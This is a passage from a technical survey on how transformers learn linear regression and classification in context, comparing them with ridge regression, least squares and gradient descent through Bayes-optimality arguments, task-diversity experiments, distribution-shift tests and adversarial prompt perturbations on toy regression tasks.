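Reproducing wrong labels does not by itself distinguish this rule from logistic regression, which can fit any labelling of 20 examples in 100 or 1,000 dimensions. The 100-dimensional case could still be used to test a full transformer, because unpenalised logistic regression would reproduce all the flipped labels there and a comparison of averages would not.

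### Telling linear classifiers apart

The classical methods can agree closely, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose class 0 has the inputs −3, −1 and 1, and class 1 has the inputs −1, 1 and 3. All three methods put the boundary at 0, and the probabilities are similar. Logistic regression has a weight of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ and gives class 1 a probability of 0.89 at the input 3. Linear discriminant analysis, with the variance averaged over all six examples, has a weight of 0.75 and gives a probability of 0.90.

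The methods respond differently to small changes in the prompt. The table shows where each method puts the boundary after either moving the class 1 example from 3 to 15 or including every class 0 example three times.

| Prompt | Class averages | Discriminant analysis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier at 15 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Class 0 tripled | 0 | 1.46 | 1.54 |

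The outlier raises the average of class 1 from 1 to 5, which also moves the midpoint between the averages. Logistic regression barely changes, because it already assigns the outlier to the right class with near certainty, so the difference between label and prediction in its gradient is almost zero. Tripling the class 0 examples leaves both averages unchanged, but the two methods that account for class size now treat class 0 as more common and require stronger evidence for class 1. A query at 1 distinguishes the three methods across these prompts. All three put it in class 1 on the original prompt. Adding the outlier changes the answer of the two methods that use averages, while tripling class 0 changes the answer of the two that account for class size.

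Two models can predict the same labels but different probabilities. Rysmakhanov and colleagues analysed a linear attention layer trained on prompts in which label 1 has probability $\sigma(\beta w^\top x)$, with a random unit vector $w$ and the same steepness $\beta$ in every prompt. With long prompts and enough training tasks, the layer's log-odds approach the true ones, although it only averages labelled inputs and rescales the result. But the right scale depends on $\beta$, and the layer's scale is fixed in its weights after training. By their formulas, a layer trained at $\beta=1$ and given a long prompt with $\beta=4$ would behave as if $\beta$ were about 1.8. Logistic regression fitted to the prompt would recover 4, though it would agree with the layer on every label because they have the same boundary.

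Such a test should vary the steepness as well as check whether the probabilities are accurate on familiar prompts. Rysmakhanov and colleagues found that more training tasks lowered the layer's error but did not always improve its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Sometimes the layer went from underconfident to overconfident. Poor calibration can therefore result from the amount of training as well as from the method.

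### A different algorithm with similar accuracy

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of softmax transformers whose accuracy was competitive with logistic regression. The tasks had three classes and seven inputs. Each class had a random direction, and an example belonged to the class whose direction fitted it best. The transformers had up to five layers, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward part.

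The trained weights had little visible structure, so Lutz and colleagues trained a second set of networks in which every layer had to work under random reorderings of the inputs and classes. This barely changed the predictions. After averaging over five training runs, the probabilities that the two sets gave to the correct class agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.98. The new weights were regular enough to replace each matrix with two numbers, which reduced a layer to

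$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\big(\alpha XX^\top+\gamma YY^\top\big),\qquad X\leftarrow X+\alpha' AX,\qquad Y\leftarrow Y+\gamma' AY .$$

The rows of $X$ are the examples' inputs and the rows of $Y$ are their labels, centred across classes when computing $A$. Each example moves towards a weighted average of examples with similar inputs and labels, so the classes contract into clusters and move apart. The query starts without a label and moves in the same way, taking on the label of the cluster it approaches.

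Unlike logistic regression, which adjusts weights while the examples stay fixed, the network changes the examples themselves and never fits a weight vector. These simplified updates reproduced the original networks' outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, so they are a good but incomplete account of the networks. They still suggest that the networks use repeated averaging rather than gradient descent on a logistic loss.

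If examples pull on each other through their inputs, as the averaging account holds, unlabelled examples should help too. Lutz and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts with 8 labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled ones, after shifting the inputs slightly towards their class directions. Its accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as they added unlabelled examples, while logistic regression's stayed flat because it can only use labelled ones. This transformer was trained on such prompts, so the gain does not show that the earlier networks could use unlabelled examples, but its weights had the same structure as theirs.

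## Why an optimal predictor matches ridge regression whatever its mechanism

Each task distribution has a single best predictor under squared error, and training pushes any sufficiently flexible network towards it, whatever the network computes internally. For linear functions with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, that predictor is exactly ridge regression. This convergence is the main objection to inferring how a network works from the fact that its predictions match those of a classical learner.

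Let $S$ be a prompt, consisting of the examples and the query input $x$. Many different functions could have produced the examples, so the query's output $y$ is still uncertain. If the network predicts $f(S)$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(S)-y)^2\mid S\big]=\big(f(S)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(y\mid S).$$

The network cannot change the second term. The first term is zero only when the prediction equals $\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]$. This is the average output over all tasks, with each task weighted by its probability given the examples. A learner that always predicts this average is the *Bayes-optimal predictor* for the task distribution.

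The first term, averaged over prompts, is also the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of the Bayes-optimal predictor. A close match on the training distribution therefore gives the same information as a low test error.

### Ridge regression as an average over weights

Suppose that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and that the outputs contain normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a weight vector $w$ given the examples is proportional to

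$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^\top x_i)^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term in the exponent measures how badly $w$ fits the examples, and the second how unusual $w$ was to begin with. The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so this is again a normal distribution, and the average of a normal distribution lies at its peak. Multiplying the exponent by $-2\sigma^2$ shows that the peak is the $w$ that minimises

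$$\sum_i (y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

This is the ridge regression objective with a penalty of $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The noise in the query's output averages to zero, so the best prediction is $w_{\text{ridge}}^\top x$.

Without noise the penalty vanishes, so the derivation predicts the change from least squares to ridge regression that Akyürek and colleagues observed as they added noise, without assuming anything about how a transformer works. On the small prompt used earlier, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and outputs 2 and 1, the best prediction at (0, 1) is

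$$\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda^2+3\lambda+1}.$$

It is −1 without noise, −0.41 when the noise variance is a quarter of the weight variance, and 0 when the two are equal.

*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) states the Gaussian result as a theorem and notes that for other distributions the optimum may be neither ridge regression nor least squares. If transformers had a built-in tendency to learn ridge regression, they should also learn it where it is not optimal. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew the regression weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Given enough training tasks, their transformers learned the optimal predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression. *In-Context Learning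 through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that transformers match the Bayes-optimal predictor at all prompt lengths for a wide range of function families.

### Training on a limited set of tasks

With unlimited Gaussian tasks, the training objective and ridge regression always agree. Raventós and colleagues separated them by drawing a fixed set of $M$ weight vectors from a standard normal distribution before training, then picking one of them at random for each prompt. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this training distribution averages over the $M$ vectors only:

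$$\hat w=\sum_{t=1}^{M}p_t\,w_t,\qquad p_t\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w_t^\top x_i)^2\Big).$$

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call this the *memorising predictor*, because it requires knowledge of the training tasks.

Suppose the only possible weight vectors are (2, −1) and (1, 1), and the noise variance is 1. On the small prompt, (2, −1) fits both examples exactly, while (1, 1) is off by 1 on each. Their relative probabilities are $1$ and $e^{-1}$, or 73% and 27% after rescaling. At the query (0, 1), the two vectors predict −1 and 1, so the memorising predictor gives −0.46. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 0.

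The difference matters most for new tasks. Given a long prompt generated with the weights (1, −1) and standard normal inputs, the memorising predictor would settle on (2, −1), the closer of the two vectors it has memorised, while ridge regression would approach (1, −1).

In the main experiments, the problems had 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. Raventós and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 128 million prompts, however many training tasks there were. They then tested it on those tasks and on new ones drawn from the full normal distribution.

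With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It was nearly optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor.

To find where the transformer switches from memorising to ridge regression, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training while keeping the tasks fixed. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), more training favoured memorising, as one would expect when the model sees more prompts per task. Above the threshold, more training moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of prompts per step or the number of steps.

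They call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the transformer departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training distribution and has a higher training loss as a result. The label depends on the choice of prior, since ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the normal distribution the tasks were drawn from. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore argue that one should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

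Minimising squared error therefore explains the match with ridge regression when the supply of tasks is unlimited, but with 33,000 tasks it favours a different predictor. Something else about the network or its training must favour ridge regression in that case. The same is true of the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 weight vectors, which also learned to handle new ones.

One possible explanation is that the transformer stores all the training tasks, but imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor. They also tested the transformer on weight vectors halfway between pairs of training tasks. After training on 32 tasks, it did no better than the memorising predictor,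 but after training on $2^{15}$ tasks it did as well as ridge regression.

Too little training is another possible explanation. A smaller network with 4 layers had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold. This makes the explanation less likely, though no finite run can rule out a later change. The threshold also rose only moderately with dimension, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weight vectors closely enough for the memorising predictor to work would grow exponentially with dimension.

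### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues proposed a formula for which of the two predictors a transformer will resemble. They treat training as a contest between them. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to contain every training task. Ridge regression is the same short procedure however many tasks there are. The log-odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps are

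$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{ridge}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, and each $K$ is the size of a predictor's code and data after compression. The formula assumes that evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of steps and that networks prefer simpler solutions. The predicted output is a weighted average,

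$$p\,f_{\text{mem}}+(1-p)\,f_{\text{ridge}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network should resemble ridge regression. If the set of tasks is small enough, the loss term later overtakes the complexity term and the network should start to memorise. Transformers go through this sequence, known as *transient generalisation*, at moderate numbers of tasks. The formula also predicts that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in a simpler setting, where the transformer estimates how often an urn yields each type of ball.

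Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformer's predictions in some of the training conditions. In linear regression, the formula then accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the transformer's predictions, including conditions left out of the fit. Because the formula fits so many training runs with only three constants, this is strong evidence that the two predictors and the trade-off describe the behaviour well. The complexity measure is less well supported, because in three of the conditions for a classification task they had to multiply the code size of the generalising predictor, the counterpart of ridge regression there, by five to get a good fit. They also fitted and tested the formula only on prompts from the training tasks.

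Their results conflict with Raventós and colleagues' claim that above the threshold, further training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, where the networks still generalised after 100,000 steps, the distance to ridge regression kept falling. But the distance to the memorising predictor fell faster, so in relative terms the networks were moving towards memorising. Both measurements can be correct, because a network can approach two predictors at once. Wurgaft and colleagues think that all these networks would probably memorise eventually, although under their formula this could take infinitely long when the two predictors are almost identical.

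*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that a network never switches to memorising when the number of tasks is above some threshold. Its tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. With more than about 256 chains, the model memorised only some of them. A linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none with more than about 5,000, which supports a true threshold but does not establish one.

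### Ridge regression as incomplete memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain why a network's predictions might come close to those of ridge regression as it trains towards the memorising predictor. They studied kernel regression, which has no equivalent of attention. It treats the whole prompt as one long input and fits a weighted sum of features that stay fixed during training.

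The memorising predictor is a complicated function of the numbers in the prompt, but one can write it as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. Kernel regression learns the low degrees first. It begins by predicting from the average of the training tasks. If that average is zero, the next useful term, of degree three, gives for standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions and $n$ examples

$$\frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}).$$

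Turnbull and Simon describe this as an approximation to ridge regression. It is also exactly the single gradient step that a linear attention layer learns, using the best learning rate for noiseless data. The approximation is close only for long prompts, because with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions the term recovers on average $n/(n+d+1)$ of the true output, or 63% for 15 examples in 8 dimensions. A fixed-feature model can learn to handle new tasks this way, but at this stage it matches ridge regression much less closely than a deep transformer does.

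The higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training tasks, such as how skewed their distribution is or how heavy its tails are. These details distinguish a finite set of tasks from a normal distribution, and learning them pulls the predictions towards the stored tasks. On this account, the number of tasks matters mainly because larger random samples are closer to a normal distribution.

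Turnbull and Simon tested this with just four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have an average of zero and equal variance in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to predict new tasks almost perfectly from 96 examples, and it had not started to memorise after a billion training prompts.

Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, few enough to memorise. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one trained on ordinary random tasks then began to memorise. When they used a symmetric set of tasks and reduced its fourth cumulant, which measures how heavy the tails are, to 30% of its usual value, memorising began later. When they set it to zero, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression throughout training. Both of these sets were symmetric, so skewness cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that the shape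 of the task distribution matters as well as the number of tasks, and that part of the theory carries over to networks that do learn their own features.

### The same match without attention

If the training distribution largely determines the predictions, networks with very different designs should also match ridge regression. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain feed-forward networks that receive the whole prompt as a single vector. In 8 dimensions and with enough computation, both the MLPs and transformers reached almost the same error as optimal ridge regression. As the number of training tasks grew, both changed from matching the memorising predictor to matching ridge regression, though transformers did so at a somewhat smaller number of tasks.

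The plain MLPs did little better than always answering zero on prompts with more than 26 examples. MLP-Mixers, which alternate between feed-forward networks applied across positions and ones applied across features, stayed close to optimal on long prompts without using attention.

*Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) compared thirteen architectures, including recurrent and convolutional networks. All of them learned linear regression in context to some degree. In the hardest version of the task, the best runs of four architectures matched ridge regression at 31 examples, the longest prompt in training. Two were transformers, and the other two were Mamba and RetNet, which do not use standard attention. The older recurrent networks came close with only a few of the settings tried.

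Von Oswald and colleagues' construction uses attention layers to carry out gradient descent. An MLP has no attention layers but can also match ridge regression, so the match alone is not evidence that a transformer uses that construction.

Architectures still differ in what they can learn. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) tested other tasks with known Bayes-optimal answers, including tracking the hidden state behind a sequence. Small transformers matched the exact probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit, while the errors of MLPs with the same capacity were orders of magnitude larger. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, succeeded only where they could accumulate fixed summaries of the data. Linear regression is such a task, which may be why so many architectures can learn it. Ridge regression needs only the running sums $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$,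 which contain 44 distinct numbers in 8 dimensions.

Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, trained simulated networks of chemical reactions, whose rates depend on the prompt, to find the labelled example most similar to the query. Accuracy on classes absent from training approached 100%. The network projects the whole prompt onto learned directions, and the strongest projection determines which chemical dominates. Transformers can solve the same sort of task by comparing the query with each example separately, which this network never does, so two different mechanisms lead to the same answers here.

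### Networks trained to imitate a chosen method

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used the optimality argument to build predictors. A user picks a prior, meaning a distribution over functions, and generates many artificial datasets from it. A transformer then learns to predict each dataset's held-out outputs from its remaining examples. Müller and colleagues call the trained transformer a *prior-data fitted network*. Training it requires a program that can sample from the prior, but not a formula for the prior.

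These networks output a whole probability distribution $q(y\mid x,D)$ for the query, given the examples $D$. Training minimises the average of $-\log q(y\mid x,D)$, which splits into two parts much as the squared error does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the correct distribution of $y$ given the examples, and $H(p)$ is its entropy, which the network cannot affect. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between $p$ and $q$, and is zero only if $q=p$. The best possible network therefore gives exactly the Bayesian answer for the chosen prior.

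Müller and colleagues first used a Gaussian process as the prior because its exact predictions are known. The transformer's predicted means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and came closer with more training datasets. The team then used Bayesian neural networks, which average over all settings of a network's weights instead of fitting a single one. These networks have no exact formula for their predictions, and the usual approximations are slow. Once trained, the transformer reached the same accuracy about 1,000 times faster than a standard variational method and 10,000 times faster than NUTS, a leading sampling method.

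NUTS draws a long series of weight settings for the neural network. The transformer predicts equally well in a single pass that takes a ten-thousandth of the time, so it cannot be carrying out the same steps.

The random two-layer networks of Garg and colleagues also form a prior of this kind. Training therefore pushed the transformer towards the Bayesian average over all networks that could have produced the examples, rather than the single network that Adam fits to a prompt.

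### The prediction still has to be computed

Defenders of the algorithmic account can accept all of this and reply that the model must still use some sequence of operations to turn the examples into a prediction, and that knowing the prediction is Bayes-optimal does not identify those operations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a model that performs ridge regression in context must compute, inside its activations, an estimator that depends on the data.

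The optimality argument explains why the network's predictions resemble those of ridge regression, but explaining how the network produces them requires an algorithm. Wurgaft and colleagues make a similar distinction and present their theory as explaining why a model learns a given strategy. Their weighted average of two predictors describes the output accurately, but this does not imply that the network computes both predictions and averages them.

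Many procedures lead to the ridge solution, including the Sherman–Morrison updates described earlier and a construction by Bai and colleagues that approximates it to any precision. Even the memorising predictor approaches ridge regression as the number of stored tasks grows, so with enough of them it would pass the same test without fitting anything to the examples.

Networks that cannot reach the optimum, such as a single linear attention layer, are more informative about the procedure. Prompts that hardly ever occur in training are also informative, because the training objective places almost no constraint on predictions for them. A network that solved the ridge equations would handle inputs of any size and direction, whereas one that had learned only a good approximation for familiar prompts could fail on directions absent from training, as some transformers do.

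## Tests that separate the transformer from least squares

Least squares has exact symmetries that an approximation need not share. Multiplying every output in the prompt by a number multiplies its prediction by the same number. Replacing every input $x$, including the query, with $Ax$ leaves its prediction unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$, as long as the examples determine the weights:

$$w'=(AX^\top XA^\top)^{-1}AX^\top y=(A^\top)^{-1}w_{\text{LS}},\qquad w'^\top (Ax)=w_{\text{LS}}^\top x .$$

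A transformer that runs least squares should therefore survive a distribution shift in the size, direction or spread of its inputs.

For example, suppose the inputs in the small prompt used earlier are doubled to (2, 0) and (2, 2) and the query to (0, 2), while the outputs stay at 2 and 1. Least squares still predicts −1. The prediction from ridge regression with a penalty of 1 changes from 0 to −0.41, and the prediction from one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes from 0.5 to 2. Nearest neighbours also passes the test, since it still predicts 1, so a transformer that passes isn't necessarily using least squares. A clear change in the transformer's prediction would rule out exact least squares.

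### Unfamiliar prompts for a trained network

Garg and colleagues took a transformer trained on linear functions and, without retraining it, tested it on eight kinds of prompt that differed from those in training. They kept the average squared length of the inputs the same as in training, except when testing scale.

In one test, the sign of each of the 20 input numbers was fixed across the examples, so all the examples lay in one *orthant*, the 20-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant. The query almost always lay in another. The transformer's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, compared with 0.02 and 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. Nearest neighbours did much worse, because no example was close to the query. The test is also evidence against the transformer using a single plain gradient step. Inputs from one orthant have a mean square of about 13 along its central direction and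 0.36 in each perpendicular direction, so even with unlimited examples and the best learning rate, one step would leave an error of about 0.89.

Three other tests gave results close to those of least squares:

- When all inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error was 0.036 at 10 examples and 0.0014 at 20. The transformer could therefore cope with inputs that were linearly dependent.
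- When the query repeated the input of one of 10 examples, the error was 0.001. On an ordinary query, no method can expect an error below 0.5 with so few examples.
- When the query was orthogonal to every example, the transformer predicted roughly zero, as the shortest least-squares solution does.

Tests with noisy outputs provide stronger evidence. With noise of variance 1, the expected error of least squares falls to 0.44 at 15 examples, climbs above 1 around 20, where least squares fits the noise exactly, and drops to 0.05 at 40, a pattern called *double descent*. Ridge regression with the right penalty avoids the peak. The transformer's error also peaked, and it closely tracked the error of least squares except near 20 examples. The transformer was trained on noiseless data, and no linear function fits more than 20 noisy examples exactly, so it had never seen such prompts in training.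 Optimality on the training distribution therefore cannot explain why it shared this weakness of least squares.

The transformer matched least squares less closely when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Garg and colleagues made the $i$-th largest variance proportional to $1/i^2$, so the largest was 400 times the smallest. The transformer followed least squares up to 10 examples, and then its error levelled off.

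Changing the scale of the inputs or weights caused the largest failures. The table gives errors at 40 examples, where least squares has zero error. Always answering zero would give an error of 1 on ordinary prompts, 9 when the inputs or weights triple, and 0.11 when they shrink to a third. The percentages show each error relative to the error from always answering zero at the same scale.

| Scale factor | Error, inputs scaled | Error, weights scaled |
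|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 (270%) | 0.0012 (1.1%) |
| 1/2 | 0.013 (5%) | 0.0008 (0.3%) |
| 1 | 0.0006 (0.06%) | 0.0006 (0.06%) |
| 2 | 0.043 (1.1%) | 0.0016 (0.04%) |
| 3 | 0.58 (6%) | 0.0278 (0.3%) |

Scaling the weights only scales the outputs, and the transformer still performed fairly well when this was done, but it was much more sensitive to the scale of the inputs. An iterative method with a fixed learning rate would show the same contrast, because whether it converges depends on the scale of the inputs and not on that of the outputs. Tripling the inputs multiplies the curvature of the loss by nine, which can make a previously suitable learning rate far too large. This kind of failure is therefore evidence against least squares but not against gradient descent with constants learned in training. The results for smaller inputs fit that explanation less well. Steps that are too small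 leave the predictions too close to zero, but the predictions should still be no worse than always answering zero, and at a scale of 1/3 the transformer's were worse.

Larger networks usually did better on the orthant and uneven-variance tests, even when their accuracy on ordinary prompts was only slightly higher. Performance on scaled inputs showed no clear trend with size. Networks trained from different random starting weights had very different errors on scaled inputs, even in 10 dimensions, although their errors on ordinary prompts were similar.

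### Directions missing from training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space, with weight vectors from the full space. The minimum-norm least-squares solution is still the best predictor for these prompts, so the training objective favoured it.

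Hill and colleagues then tested the transformer on inputs from the 10-dimensional subspace orthogonal to the first. For least squares this is the same problem in rotated coordinates, and its error again reaches zero after 10 examples. The transformer's error was far higher, and it also did badly on inputs from the full space. Plain gradient descent also treats all directions alike, so these failures are equally strong evidence against both methods as models of the transformer.

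Garg and colleagues did the reverse in their low-dimensional test. They trained their transformer on all 20 dimensions and found that restricting it to 10 did little harm.

Perhaps the restricted transformer still runs least squares, but only on the part of each input that lies in the training subspace. To check, Hill and colleagues blended familiar and unfamiliar components:

$$x=t\,P_Az+(1-t)\,P_Bz .$$

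Here $z$ is an ordinary 20-dimensional input, $P_A$ projects onto the training subspace and $P_B$ onto the orthogonal one. They compared the transformer with least squares fitted to the projected inputs $P_Ax$ and the original outputs. The missing component acts as noise for this learner, so after 40 examples its expected squared error is

$$10(1-t)^2\Big(1+\frac{10}{29}\Big)\approx 13.4\,(1-t)^2 .$$

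The transformer's error also grew as $t$ fell, but it did not match the error of projected least squares. Blending also shortens the inputs, to half their usual squared length at $t=0.5$, which may have contributed to the error. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that the transformer ignores unfamiliar directions and runs least squares on the rest.

Hill and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs. This is weaker evidence against least squares, because least squares is no longer the best predictor for the training distribution. A learner that knows which 10-dimensional subspace contains the weights needs only 10 examples, while least squares needs 20. In further runs with 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, the transformer's error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace. The transformer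 had therefore learned to use the restriction, which would explain why it failed on weights outside the subspace.

### Two directions that mark familiar prompts

To see what changes inside the network, Hill and colleagues examined the final internal vectors it uses to compute its predictions. For each prompt, they collected these vectors at every input position and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they were largest.

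The first two directions were almost identical across prompts from the training subspace, but varied across prompts from the orthogonal subspace or the full space. Hill and colleagues measured how well each prompt's first two directions matched a reference pair, and set a range that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell within it, but only 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace did. For a transformer trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so its internal vectors did not distinguish the two subspaces.

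The restricted transformer's predictions also depend mostly on the two directions. When Hill and colleagues removed everything else from its final vectors, the predictions changed by a mean squared difference of 0.195, compared with a variance of 10 for the true outputs in the training subspace. Error was lower when the match to the reference directions was closer (a correlation of −0.56), but the calculation pooled familiar and unfamiliar prompts, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

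These directions are a useful sign that a prompt is unlike the training data, but they do not identify the algorithm. A network that predicts a single number could concentrate its final vectors in a few directions whatever algorithm it used.

### The precision of the answers

Hill and colleagues also found a large gap on prompts from the training distribution. With fewer examples than dimensions, the transformer's error was similar to that of least squares. With more examples than dimensions, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower. They conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on these prompts. The comparison is harsh, because with this many noiseless examples least squares is exact except for rounding error. Their ridge regression baseline also had an error several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares.

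In the workshop paper *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues reported a similar gap. The mean squared error of their transformers levelled off at around $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. In their later experiments with deeper networks, described earlier, the error levelled off at around $10^{-8}$. The floor evidently depends on the set-up, but neither set of experiments removed it.

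In the later work, Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers between positions and to apply a fixed linear transformation with a mean squared error of $10^{-8}$ or less. Even eight-layer transformers only reached about $10^{-6}$ when multiplying pairs of numbers.

A comparison with another architecture suggests that training also limits precision. BaseConv, a convolutional network that can multiply its internal values exactly, runs gradient descent to an error of about $10^{-13}$ with hand-written weights. But when Liu and colleagues trained it on regression problems in the usual way, it did no better than a transformer. Limited precision therefore does not prove that a network cannot represent gradient descent, because standard training may not find an accurate version.

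Liu and colleagues got much closer by training a three-layer BaseConv to output the gradient itself, using a procedure that reduced random noise in the weight updates. Applying this network repeatedly reduced the error to about $10^{-12}$.

They also tested the networks with larger outputs. Multiplying the true weights by 10 should multiply the squared error of a learner with the symmetries of least squares by 100. A 12-layer transformer's error rose by a factor of $10^8$. Garg and colleagues' transformer did much better with tripled weights, but its error on ordinary prompts was also far higher, so small failures would have been less visible. BaseConv's error grew about 10,000 times less than the transformer's. A linear attention model trained to output gradients did almost as badly as the transformer on unfamiliar problems, and its repeated updates eventually diverged. Training a network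 to imitate an algorithm's steps therefore does not guarantee that it will work on inputs of every size.

### Prompts designed to mislead

Random shifts test only a few kinds of unfamiliar prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) uses *hijacking attacks*, which change the input or output of one or more examples in the prompt until the model gives a chosen wrong answer to the query. If two learners use the same method, a prompt that misleads one should also mislead the other.

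The small prompt shows how such attacks can separate learners, since changing one output can affect least squares much more than some alternatives. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), least squares predicts $y_2-y_1$ at the query (0, 1). An attacker can make it predict 5 by changing the first output from 2 to −4. One gradient step still predicts 0.5, because the first input is orthogonal to the query and its output has no effect. The prediction of ridge regression with a penalty of 1 rises only from 0 to 1.2.

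Anwar and colleagues proved that changing one example in the prompt can make a trained linear attention layer predict any chosen value, and noted that least squares has a similar weakness. Transformers with the GPT-2 architecture were also vulnerable, but to different prompts. Attacks on the linear layer, which performs one step of gradient descent, did not mislead the transformers, and attacks transferred poorly between the transformers and least squares.

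Two approximations to least squares can have different small errors on ordinary prompts, and an attacker can search for prompts that make those errors large. So it is unsurprising that prompts designed to mislead a transformer do not mislead least squares. It is more informative that prompts designed to mislead least squares do not mislead the transformer, because a transformer that still approximated least squares on those prompts would be misled too.

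Attacks transferred well between small transformers, but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random seeds and had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn different algorithms. The networks could also have learned the same approximate procedure with different errors, in which case an attack designed to exploit one network's errors may not work on another. In either case, testing one trained transformer does not reliably show how another will behave far from its training data.

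Training can also make transformers more resistant than least squares to attacked prompts. When Anwar and colleagues included such prompts in training, the transformers became more resistant, even to attacks on more examples than they had faced in training.

### Does broader training help?

One reply to Hill and colleagues is that training cannot teach a network to handle directions absent from its training inputs. A transformer first multiplies each input by a learned matrix. If no training input has a component in some direction, the training loss gives almost no information about how that matrix or later layers should treat that direction.

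*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a single softmax layer. The proof assumes that every input is one of a few orthogonal vectors, and the layer learns to attend to examples whose input equals the query. If the test vectors are orthogonal to all the training vectors, every attention score is zero. The softmax then spreads attention evenly over the possible inputs, so the prediction is no better than a random guess.

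They also show that covering every direction is not always enough. The layer attends just as evenly when the test vectors span the same space as the training vectors but the query points along the average of the training vectors. This result explains how a network can fail on new directions, but it does not directly describe the deep networks of Hill and colleagues, because this layer matches inputs and does not solve regression equations.

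The reply explains the failure, but the failure still counts against the claim that the transformer runs least squares. By the symmetry above, a general least-squares routine in the later layers would still work if the first matrix distorted the unfamiliar directions, as long as the distorted inputs remained distinguishable. So either the later layers must also depend on the training directions, or the first matrix must lose information about the other directions.

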